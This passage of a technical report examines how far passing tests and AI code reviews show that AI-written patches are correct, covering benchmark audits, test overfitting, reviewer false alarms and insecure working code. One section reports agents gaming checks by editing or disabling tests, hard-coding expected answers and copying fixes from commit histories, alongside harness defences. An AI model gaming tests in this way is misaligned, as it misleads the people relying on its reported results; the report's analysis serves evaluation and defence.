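A checkpoint also preserves any errors the tests don't detect. For example, a harness would have saved the plausible patch that deleted the library's date check and reverted to it whenever a later revision failed a test.

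## What passing tests show about a change

The value of a passing test depends on what it checks, where its expected answer came from, and whether the agent could see the result while it was still changing the code.

### Four kinds of test

A reproduction test demonstrates a reported fault. It should fail on the old code and pass on the new, as the library's due-date test did. A pass is good evidence that the change fixed the tested case, but weak evidence about other cases.

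A regression test should pass both before and after the change. A pass is evidence that the change didn't break the behaviour the test covers. It can't show that the change did what the user asked, since a change that does nothing would also pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench uses these tests, which it calls "pass-to-pass", along with "fail-to-pass" tests, which should fail before the change and pass after it.

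A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Researchers often compare an agent's patch with the fix that the project's developers eventually merged. Matching results show only that the two versions agree on those inputs. If the results differ, the patch may be wrong, the developers' fix may be wrong, or both may be acceptable. A team working on a new bug has no finished fix to compare with, so this comparison is more useful for auditing benchmarks than for everyday repairs.

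A hidden test can be any of these, as long as the agent never sees it. Because the agent can't fit its code to the test, a pass is better evidence that the code works beyond the agent's own examples. The result has to stay hidden too, because an agent that learns whether each attempt passed can keep trying until one does. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of 33 earlier studies and benchmarks, therefore classes a test as visible if the agent learns its result.

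### One misreading, two mistakes

Suppose the library gives its agent a new rule: "Members can keep a book for at most three loan periods." The original loan is the first period, so the rule allows two renewals. The agent takes it to mean three renewals and writes this code and test, leaving out the date check for brevity:

```
def can_renew(loan):
    return loan.renewals < 3

def test_renewal_limit():
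    assert can_renew(Loan(renewals=2))
    assert not can_renew(Loan(renewals=3))
```

Each `assert` line states something that must be true for the test to pass. The test fails on the old code, which had no limit, and passes on the new code, so running it with and without the change doesn't reveal the mistake. But a member who has renewed twice has already had three loan periods, so the first `assert` line requires the wrong answer. If the agent wrote ten more tests, they would probably contain the same mistake. A librarian who knew the rule would expect the renewal to be refused, and a test with `assert not can_renew(Loan(renewals=2))` would fail on the new code.

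A test can also be accurate but too narrow. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may write a fix for non-empty lists, test only those, and conclude that it has solved the problem.

### Code that fits the agent's own tests

Code is overfitted to the tests used to develop it if it passes them but fails other tests for the same task. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often this happens on 449 real bug reports from Python projects. For each report, Agentless produced a patch, and a separate system used the same model to write a test that reproduces the bug. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the patches that had passed the generated tests.

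They also tried to improve the patches that failed the generated tests. In a loop of up to 15 rounds, the model could change the code or the test until the test failed on the old code and passed on the new. The table shows how many of the patches that passed the generated tests went on to fail the hidden ones:

| Model | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
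| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

With Claude, the loop got 22 more patches through the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Of the eight that passed, one had already been correct before the loop. The loop also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches.

Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. In one of the study's examples, Django, a framework for building websites, was incorrectly displaying data stored in the JSON text format. The revised patch passed the generated test, which contained only one simple, valid piece of data. It failed the hidden test because it showed a placeholder for data that couldn't be written as JSON, where the test required the data itself.

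Hiding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether its code had passed didn't solve the problem. In those versions of the experiment, 57 to 72 percent of the newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests, though each version had only 14 to 18 such patches. Giving the model the hidden reproduction tests worked much better, but 5.8 percent of Claude's passing patches and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's failed regression tests.

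More recent work also finds that models' tests accept many wrong patches. In the training experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, 26.8 percent of the repairs accepted by the model's tests were correct before training, compared with 41.7 percent after. These figures depend on how many wrong repairs the researchers included, so they don't predict the rate in ordinary use.

### What wider testing finds

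*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench checks each patch without running the test files that the developers left unchanged when they fixed the bug. A patch can break behaviour covered by those files and still count as a solution.

The study examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all the available developer tests, 68 of the patches, or 7.8 percent, failed. They also built PatchDiff, a tool that generates differential tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix. It found differences in 260 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developer tests. Only 45 patches were caught by both checks, so neither could replace the other.

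A patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A bug report often doesn't specify what should happen with an unusual input, and the developers' own fix may handle it in a particular way only by accident. The 68 failures are therefore firmer evidence of faults than the 260 differences.

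The software that reads the test results can be wrong too. UTBoost, an audit that Wu and colleagues cite, corrected errors in how SWE-bench interpreted its test logs. Those corrections alone changed the results for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### How well current models' tests judge patches

A good set of tests accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both on 619 tasks. They collected patches from many coding agents and labelled them using each benchmark's official tests, which gave an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. They then had agents write tests for each task and ran those tests on the original code, the developers' fix and all the collected patches.

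| Model | Reproduced the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

Tests counted as reproducing the bug only if they failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the tests reproduced the bug and also judged every collected patch correctly. The differences between the top three models in that column could be due to chance.

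The last column is a very strict measure. A set of tests that classified each patch correctly 99 percent of the time, independently, would classify all 134 correctly on only about 26 percent of tasks. The researchers also removed tasks on which agents consistently reproduced the bug, so the rates on ordinary tasks may be higher.

The middle columns are more useful for deciding how far to trust a result. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, 60 of them correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept and reject them at the rates in the table. The tests would accept about 30 correct patches and at most five wrong ones, so a pass would be fairly good evidence that a patch is correct. But they would also reject about 30 correct patches, so a failure would be much weaker evidence that a patch is wrong. If only 10 of the 100 patches were correct, a pass would be much less reassuring, because the tests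 would accept about five correct patches and up to ten wrong ones.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests shows both kinds of error. It was written for a bug in Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The test correctly reproduced the bug, but unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The bug report mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so some of the measured errors may be reasonable differences from the official tests.

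### When stricter tests reject correct code

Running additional tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass or leave it unchanged. The newly rejected patches may be faulty, or the new tests may check for something the task never required.

In the SWE-ABS project, Wu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, and some turned out to be too strict. Before the main evaluation, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular details of the developers' fixes, and they revised or removed those tests. The remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because some of the remaining tests could also be too strict.

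Strict filtering can discard many correct patches. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers used generated tests to choose among patches. Of the patches that passed the filter, 47.8 percent were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter kept only 20 percent of all the correct patches. Some filters do improve the final choice. A repair tool's first choice was correct in 176 cases without a filter, 127 with an older filter called PATCH-SIM, and 185 with a newer one called PRISM.

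### Giving the tests to a separate agent

ExecCritic, the system that Tao and colleagues built, divides the work between two agents so that the one writing the code can't adjust the tests to suit it:

1. The test agent reads the bug report and the original code, and writes a test. It never sees the other agent's patch.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code, where it must fail. The test agent has up to five attempts at this.
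3. The harness freezes the test, and a repair agent writes a patch.
4. If the patch fails the test, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the code up to five times. It can't edit the test, but it can submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.
5. The first patch that passes goes to the benchmark's hidden tests for the final score.

The researchers used Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, for both agents and trained each for its role. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

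| Source of the frozen test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own reproduction tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with a frozen test from a separate, untrained test agent than with none. Only 22.2 percent of that agent's tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. Training raised this to 62.2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8 percent. A bad test can lead the repair agent to change correct code to satisfy a requirement that doesn't exist.

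The best result without outside help is 72.6 percent, 11.4 points above the original 61.2. Training the repair agent accounts for 7.1 of those points, and the trained test agent's feedback adds the other 4.3. The full system also does more computation than the original agent, which may account for some of the gain. The main comparisons vary the quality of the tests more than who writes them, so they don't show how much using separate agents for repair and testing adds.

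With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both roles, the success rate rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with harder tasks and larger changes. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test often covers too little of a Pro task, since these tasks have a median of three reproduction tests, compared with one on Verified. Writing the test separately also doesn't help when both agents misunderstand the request in the same way, for example if both misread the library's rule on the number of renewals.

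### What happened to SWE-bench

Many results about coding agents, including ExecCritic's, rely on SWE-bench Verified for the final evaluation. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

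They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs together, but the description covered only one of them. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 tasks were flawed, so at least 16 percent of all 500 have serious problems.

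The other problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes from memory. Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the developers' fix can supply a function name that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention. A higher score may therefore partly reflect better memory of the fixes.

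OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests or misleading descriptions, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

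Other audits found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15 to 24 percent of tasks are unsolvable. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests produced 8 percent false positives and 25 percent false negatives. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes this as a wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed.

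AI companies now report other benchmarks. The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1 and FrontierCode 1.1. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete from the command line. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, and its graders check what the program does instead of looking for a particular implementation.

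FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin, tests whether a change is good enough to merge. It combines hidden tests with a scoring guide by the project's maintainers that covers criteria such as style and adherence to project conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers created the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

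GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, 74.1 percent on DeepSWE and 53.3 percent on FrontierCode's harder set. The gap between the DeepSWE and FrontierCode scores doesn't measure how many working patches are unfit to merge, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. SWE-bench Verified can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent built on the same model, since the flawed tests and the model's memorized solutions are the same for both.

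### Agents that change or evade the tests

An agent can also get a passing result by weakening or disabling a test, or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Ahmed and colleagues studied a refinement loop in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test in four of its 22 successful cases and GPT-4o in six of its 22. The loop allowed those edits, and some may have corrected bad tests, so these counts don't show how often current agents cheat.

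Some newer models have taken another shortcut by copying solutions from projects' commit histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding this. A harness can guard against agents editing tests by running the final tests from a copy they can't edit, and against copying by removing later commits from the repository they work in. Reviewers can also check the diff for changes to test files.

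### What a test record should state

"All tests pass" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for studies of automated repair, and most of it applies to an ordinary pull request. For the library's renewal fix, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The requirement and the starting version of the code | Members can renew on the due date; the commit the agent started from |
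| Who wrote the tests, when, and what the agent saw | The agent wrote the due-date test before the fix and saw every result; no hidden tests |
| Where the expected answers came from | The library's lending rules, as stated in the request |
| Which tests ran, in what environment, and the result of each | The new test failed before the fix; afterwards all 212 passed, with none skipped; Python and package versions |
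| How many patches and revisions the agent tried, and why it stopped | One patch, no revisions; stopped when the full suite passed |
| Disagreements and untested cases | No test checks which time zone determines "today" |

Skipped tests, timeouts and crashes need separate counts because none is a pass or a clear failure of the code. The number of attempts matters because an agent that tries 40 patches has more chances to find one that exploits a weak test. If the agent changed a test after seeing its own code fail, the record should include that change.

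A harness can easily fill in most of this from its logs. The untested cases are harder to list, because the agent may have overlooked some of them. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether such records lead to better decisions. In this example, though, the last row would direct the reviewer to the time-zone question.

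## Having another AI model review the code

A reviewer might raise the time-zone question, which rerunning the library's 212 tests would never do. Many teams now have another AI model read the finished diff, either before a person does or instead of one. The reviewing model may give a verdict, write comments or rewrite the code. A mistaken rewrite can break a working change directly, while a mistaken comment mostly wastes time unless the coding agent acts on it.

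### Who can do the review

The simplest option is to have the same model review the code in a fresh session. The harness opens a new conversation that contains the diff, and perhaps the original request, but none of the other text the agent produced while writing the code. Leaving that text out is meant to make the model less inclined to accept its earlier reasoning.

A team can also use a different model, usually from another company. It has had different training and may notice different things, but the team then has to pay a second provider and send it the code.

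Commercial review agents, such as CodeRabbit, Greptile and GitHub's Copilot code review, automatically join a pull request and comment on particular lines. Besides reading the diff, Copilot's reviewer plans its review, explores the rest of the repository, and reads linked bug reports to check that the code matches the request. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a set of review agents called Claude Ship in beta in November 2026.

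A separate review product may use the same model that wrote the code. Since August 2026, Copilot code review has been able to automatically review pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent, according to GitHub (2026). In a LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said that the agents that write code also review it, though a company that sells code review sponsored the survey.

### Why two reviewers can miss the same fault

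Suppose each of two reviewers passes a share *f* of faulty changes. It is tempting to multiply, and conclude that both will pass only *f*² of them. That is right only if one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. In general:

share of faulty changes that both pass = f² + D

D, the dependence term, is the covariance between the reviewers' misses. It is zero when the misses are unrelated and positive when the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

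If f = 0.20, the first reviewer passes 20 of 100 faulty changes. If D = 0, the second reviewer passes a fifth of those 20, so four get past both. If D = 0.06, the second reviewer passes half of them, so ten get past both. D can be at most f − f², which is 0.16 here. At that value, both reviewers miss the same 20 changes, so the second review catches no additional faults.

Two copies of one model share all their training, so a large D is unsurprising. But D can be positive even for reviewers with nothing in common, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 5 percent of the easy faults and 35 percent of the hard ones, and half the faults are of each kind. Then f is still 0.20, but 6.25 percent of the faults will get past both reviewers, instead of the 4 percent that would if all faults were equally hard to see. A vague request has a similar effect on two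 reviewers, just as it does on separate agents that write the code and the tests.

Different companies' models also seem to make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Song cites, analyzed more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Most of those questions were multiple-choice, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to code review.

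### What a second model adds

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap in October 2026, using the 150 planted errors from the earlier self-review experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work and, according to the run logs, also planted the errors. Song compared reviews by Claude in a fresh session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the errors (56.7 percent), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 percent), a statistically significant difference. However, the GPT-5.4 review alone also found 64, so much of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material rather than from using a different model. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair's lead shrank to 4.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

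The counts also give a value for D. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Because these rates differ, their product replaces f². If the misses were unrelated, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors (150 × 94/150 × 86/150). They missed 65 of the same errors, which makes D about 0.07. Their misses overlapped more than chance would predict, even though the models come from different developers.

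As noted earlier, a review in a fresh session was not by itself reliably better than a single review in the original session. The two kinds of review also found much the same errors, with about as much overlap as between repeated reviews of the same kind.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports:

- The Claude reviews survive only as summaries that another Claude session wrote into files, with no raw output to check them against. In one run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.
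- A program matched the findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords in Korean. In the run behind the headline result, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have given Claude too little credit.
- GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer files.
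- The headline comparison uses one of the better combinations of runs. Across all of them, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and Claude pairs 30.0 to 42.7 percent.

Only ten of the 30 pieces were code. On those, the fresh Claude review had an F1 score of 40.7 percent and GPT-5.4 had 37.2 percent. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors but made more complaints that matched no planted error. The case for using a second model is therefore weaker for code than it appears from the headline figure.

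GitHub has rebuilt Copilot code review around the same idea. Several independent reviewers, eight in the top tier, read the same change, and the service merges their comments. With a budget of $3, mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3 to 66.2 percent, according to the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026). The gain is useful, but about a third of the critical bugs still got through.

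### When the reviewer rewrites the code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested what happens when the reviewer also has the last word. In July 2026 they reported on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in Codex wrote a solution, and then one of the two reviewed it and returned a final program. The reviewer couldn't run any code. Hidden tests judged the result:

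| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Review helped Codex's drafts whichever model reviewed them. It didn't help Claude's drafts, and Codex's reviews made them significantly worse. In one case, Codex replaced a working solution with one that used a different data structure and failed.

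The break-even formula for self-correction explains this pattern. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's 10 wrong drafts (a = 0.30) and broke 13 of its 106 correct ones (b is about 0.12), so review helps only if fewer than 71 percent of the drafts are already correct, and 91 percent of Claude's were. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, a was 0.79 and b was 0.06. That puts the break-even point at 93 percent, and only 72 percent of Codex's drafts were correct.

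These results don't show that Claude is the better reviewer in general, because it was also much better at writing code for these problems, and a strong model can help a weak one more than the reverse. One of the fixes also required little reasoning, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing program from reading Codex's answer. Claude working alone cost $0.23 per task and got 106 right, so it was cheaper and slightly more accurate than Codex with Claude as reviewer. Newer models have since replaced both.

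The instructions probably caused some of the damage. The reviewer always had to return a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that step. A team can also limit the reviewer to writing comments, and rerun the tests after any resulting edits.

### False alarms

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met written requirements. On one set of 164 correct programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2 percent when it also had to explain its answer and supply a fix. But the fuller request also reduced the number of buggy versions it accepted, from four of 164 to none.

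Jin and Chen sorted the mistaken objections into types. Some models added requirements that nobody had stated, and others raised concerns about extreme inputs or predicted crashes that the code couldn't cause. For example, a reviewer might reject the library fix for not handling a loan with no due date, even though every loan in the system has one.

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and found far fewer false alarms. The table gives the average share of correct programs that the models rejected:

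| | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, same scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After an audit of the programs' labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After checking disputed programs against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows differ from the second because many of the "correct" programs were wrong. One benchmark's tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed. Even after the audit, Farrag found defects in 79 more programs. Some apparent false alarms were therefore good reviews that the benchmark had marked as errors. The lowest figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest at the programs that models had rejected. They also leave out programs that fail only at extreme numerical values, and counting those as correct raises the rates to 5.0 and 8.7 percent.

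A 5.9 percent false-alarm rate matters more when fewer changes are faulty. Farrag's models caught about 99 percent of the buggy programs. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer with these rates flags nearly all 10 and about five correct ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are real. If only one in 100 is faulty, it flags that one and about six correct changes, so most of its warnings are false. Adding a second reviewer and acting on a warning from either catches more faults, but could nearly double the false alarms.

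With current models, asking for an explanation and a fix seems worth the extra false alarms. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1 percent of their fixes passed the tests, and other models judged that 99.5 percent of the explanations identified the planted fault. A developer can check a rejection much faster when it comes with such an explanation.

Running the code can remove some of the remaining false alarms. Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's fix, and overrules the reviewer if the two behave the same or if only the fix fails. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, but it also let through 11 buggy programs that the models had caught. Showing the reviewer the results of running the examples in the requirement helped less, lowering false alarms by 1.5 points.

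### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The 99 percent catch rate is for short, self-contained programs with a planted bug and a complete statement of what the code should do. Real pull requests are much harder. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' reviews of 350 real pull requests with human reviewers' comments. Given only the diff, the models found between 15 and 31 percent of the issues that people had raised. The study is from March 2026, so current models may do better. The figure also measures agreement with people more than the share of bugs caught, because people comment on matters such as project conventions and design, which a model can't easily infer from a diff, and the models may have found real problems that the human reviewers missed.

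In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58 percent of planted factual errors and 53 percent of contradictions between parts of the work, but only 26 percent of errors that depended on the setting in which someone would use the work and 21 percent of the places where a needed function was missing. Most of this material wasn't code, but the same ordering is plausible for code, because a reviewer can see a wrong comparison in the code but has to know that a time-zone rule is needed to notice that it's missing. Giving the reviewer the original request and the project's rules might help it find omissions, though Song's results don't settle whether it does.

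### How vendors measure review agents

Companies that sell review agents often publish their own benchmarks, and the results depend heavily on who runs them. Greptile's agent scored 82 percent on a benchmark Greptile had designed, with 50 data points from five repositories. When Augment Code, a competitor, tested it on the same repositories, it scored 45 percent. DeepSource, which also sells code review, describes this and other cases in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. In another, the vendor Qodo had one language model insert the bugs for its benchmark and another do the grading. Bugs that a model invents may be easier for models to find than the ones people and agents produce by accident.

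GitHub released an open benchmark, ReviewBench, in October 2026. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) say in *ReviewBench* that it uses representative pull requests from GitHub and draws its list of known issues from more than one source. Using more than one source should help, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real change. If the list contains only what human reviewers noticed, a model that finds another bug is marked as raising a false alarm. But GitHub also sells a review agent, so results from outside groups will carry more weight.

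### Evidence from real projects

Developers mostly like AI review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, 82 percent had used AI to review code. Seventy-eight percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent thought it had made them worse. The survey found no sign that AI had relieved developers of the growing volume of changes to review.

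*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites a large study in which developers addressed 60 percent of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. An ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong, and people may find it easier to ignore a program than a colleague. GitHub says Copilot's reviewer makes no comments in 29 percent of reviews, to avoid noise, and averages about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub also tracks whether developers resolve the issues before merging, but its post doesn't say how often they do.

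Chowdhury and Ferdous also compared outcomes for agentic pull requests. Developers merged 45.2 percent of the 281 that only review agents had commented on and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The obvious explanation is that maintainers comment on changes that interest them, so a pull request that no person discusses may have had poor prospects from the start. The researchers blame noisy comments, because fewer than a third of the comments raised a significant problem, by their count, in 60.2 percent of the abandoned pull requests that agents reviewed. But they didn't count the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

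*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the subject, covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects and compares each project before and after it adopted AI reviewers. The time to a decision, measured per thousand lines of code, fell by 2.5 days from 8.5 days in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and by 4.5 days from 10.4 days in those that moved quickly to review agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

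Zhong and colleagues also report that the quality of review didn't improve, which they measured by counting "review smells", warning signs in the process such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes over two days. Most of the difference between AI-assisted and human-only reviews came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16 percent of human-only reviews and an average of 53 percent of those involving agents. A project that runs one review agent on every pull request will always show this smell. Depending on a single reviewer is a risk, for the reasons behind D, but the study didn't count missed bugs, so it doesn't show that more faults got through.

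More worryingly, in 75 to 95 percent of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Someone who relies on the agent's summary will tend to miss whatever the agent missed, so the two approvals aren't independent either. Reading the diff before the agent's comments would probably make the person's review more independent, but it would save less time.

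Evidence on what happens after merging is scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company where the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. It looked for a rise in reversed changes and follow-up fixes, which would suggest that more faulty code was getting through, and found no sudden drop in quality. A slow decline would be harder to detect, as would faults nobody has run into yet.

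## Checking AI-written code for security flaws

Working code can still be insecure, like the library page that doesn't check who owns a loan. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar flaw in early 2026. The site worked, but anyone who found a key in its web pages could read and change almost everything in its main database. According to Fortune (2026), the key gave access to about 1.5 million bot "passwords", tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages.

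Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the security company that found the flaw, explains that Moltbook's database service is designed for websites to include a public key, so having the key in the web pages was not itself a mistake. Separate rules are supposed to limit which records each visitor can reach, and Moltbook had none. A Wiz researcher told Fortune that the site was entirely "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code and nobody examined it, and that Wiz had found the same problem in many other vibe-coded applications. Human programmers sometimes forget these rules too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (2026), Moltbook's founder said he had written no code himself, and the site closed the hole after Wiz reported it. The figures therefore describe what an attacker could have taken.

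### Measuring function and security together

Functional tests would have missed Moltbook's flaw, but security tests alone can mislead too, because a program that does nothing also leaks nothing. Researchers therefore use the functional-and-secure rate:

functional-and-secure rate = tasks on which the same code passes both the functional and the security tests ÷ all tasks

Wu, Ge and colleagues (October 2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured this rate for six models working as coding agents. Their benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 are publicly recorded flaws, mostly in open-source projects, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers turned each one into tasks as follows:

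1. They took the project in its flawed state and removed some code: the function that contained the flaw, the whole file, or a larger part of the project. This gave three tasks per vulnerability, or 450 in all.
2. They wrote a specification of what the missing code should do. Every statement in it had to be true of both the flawed version and the fixed one, so it neither asked for the flaw nor mentioned the protection.
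3. The agent wrote the code, with no network access and up to 500 steps.
4. Hidden functional tests checked that the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
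| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code on 410 tasks, but 297 of those programs were vulnerable to the attack. Kimi K3 had the highest rate of working code but the lowest rate of code that was both working and secure, so a team that chose its agent by functional tests alone could have picked the least secure one.

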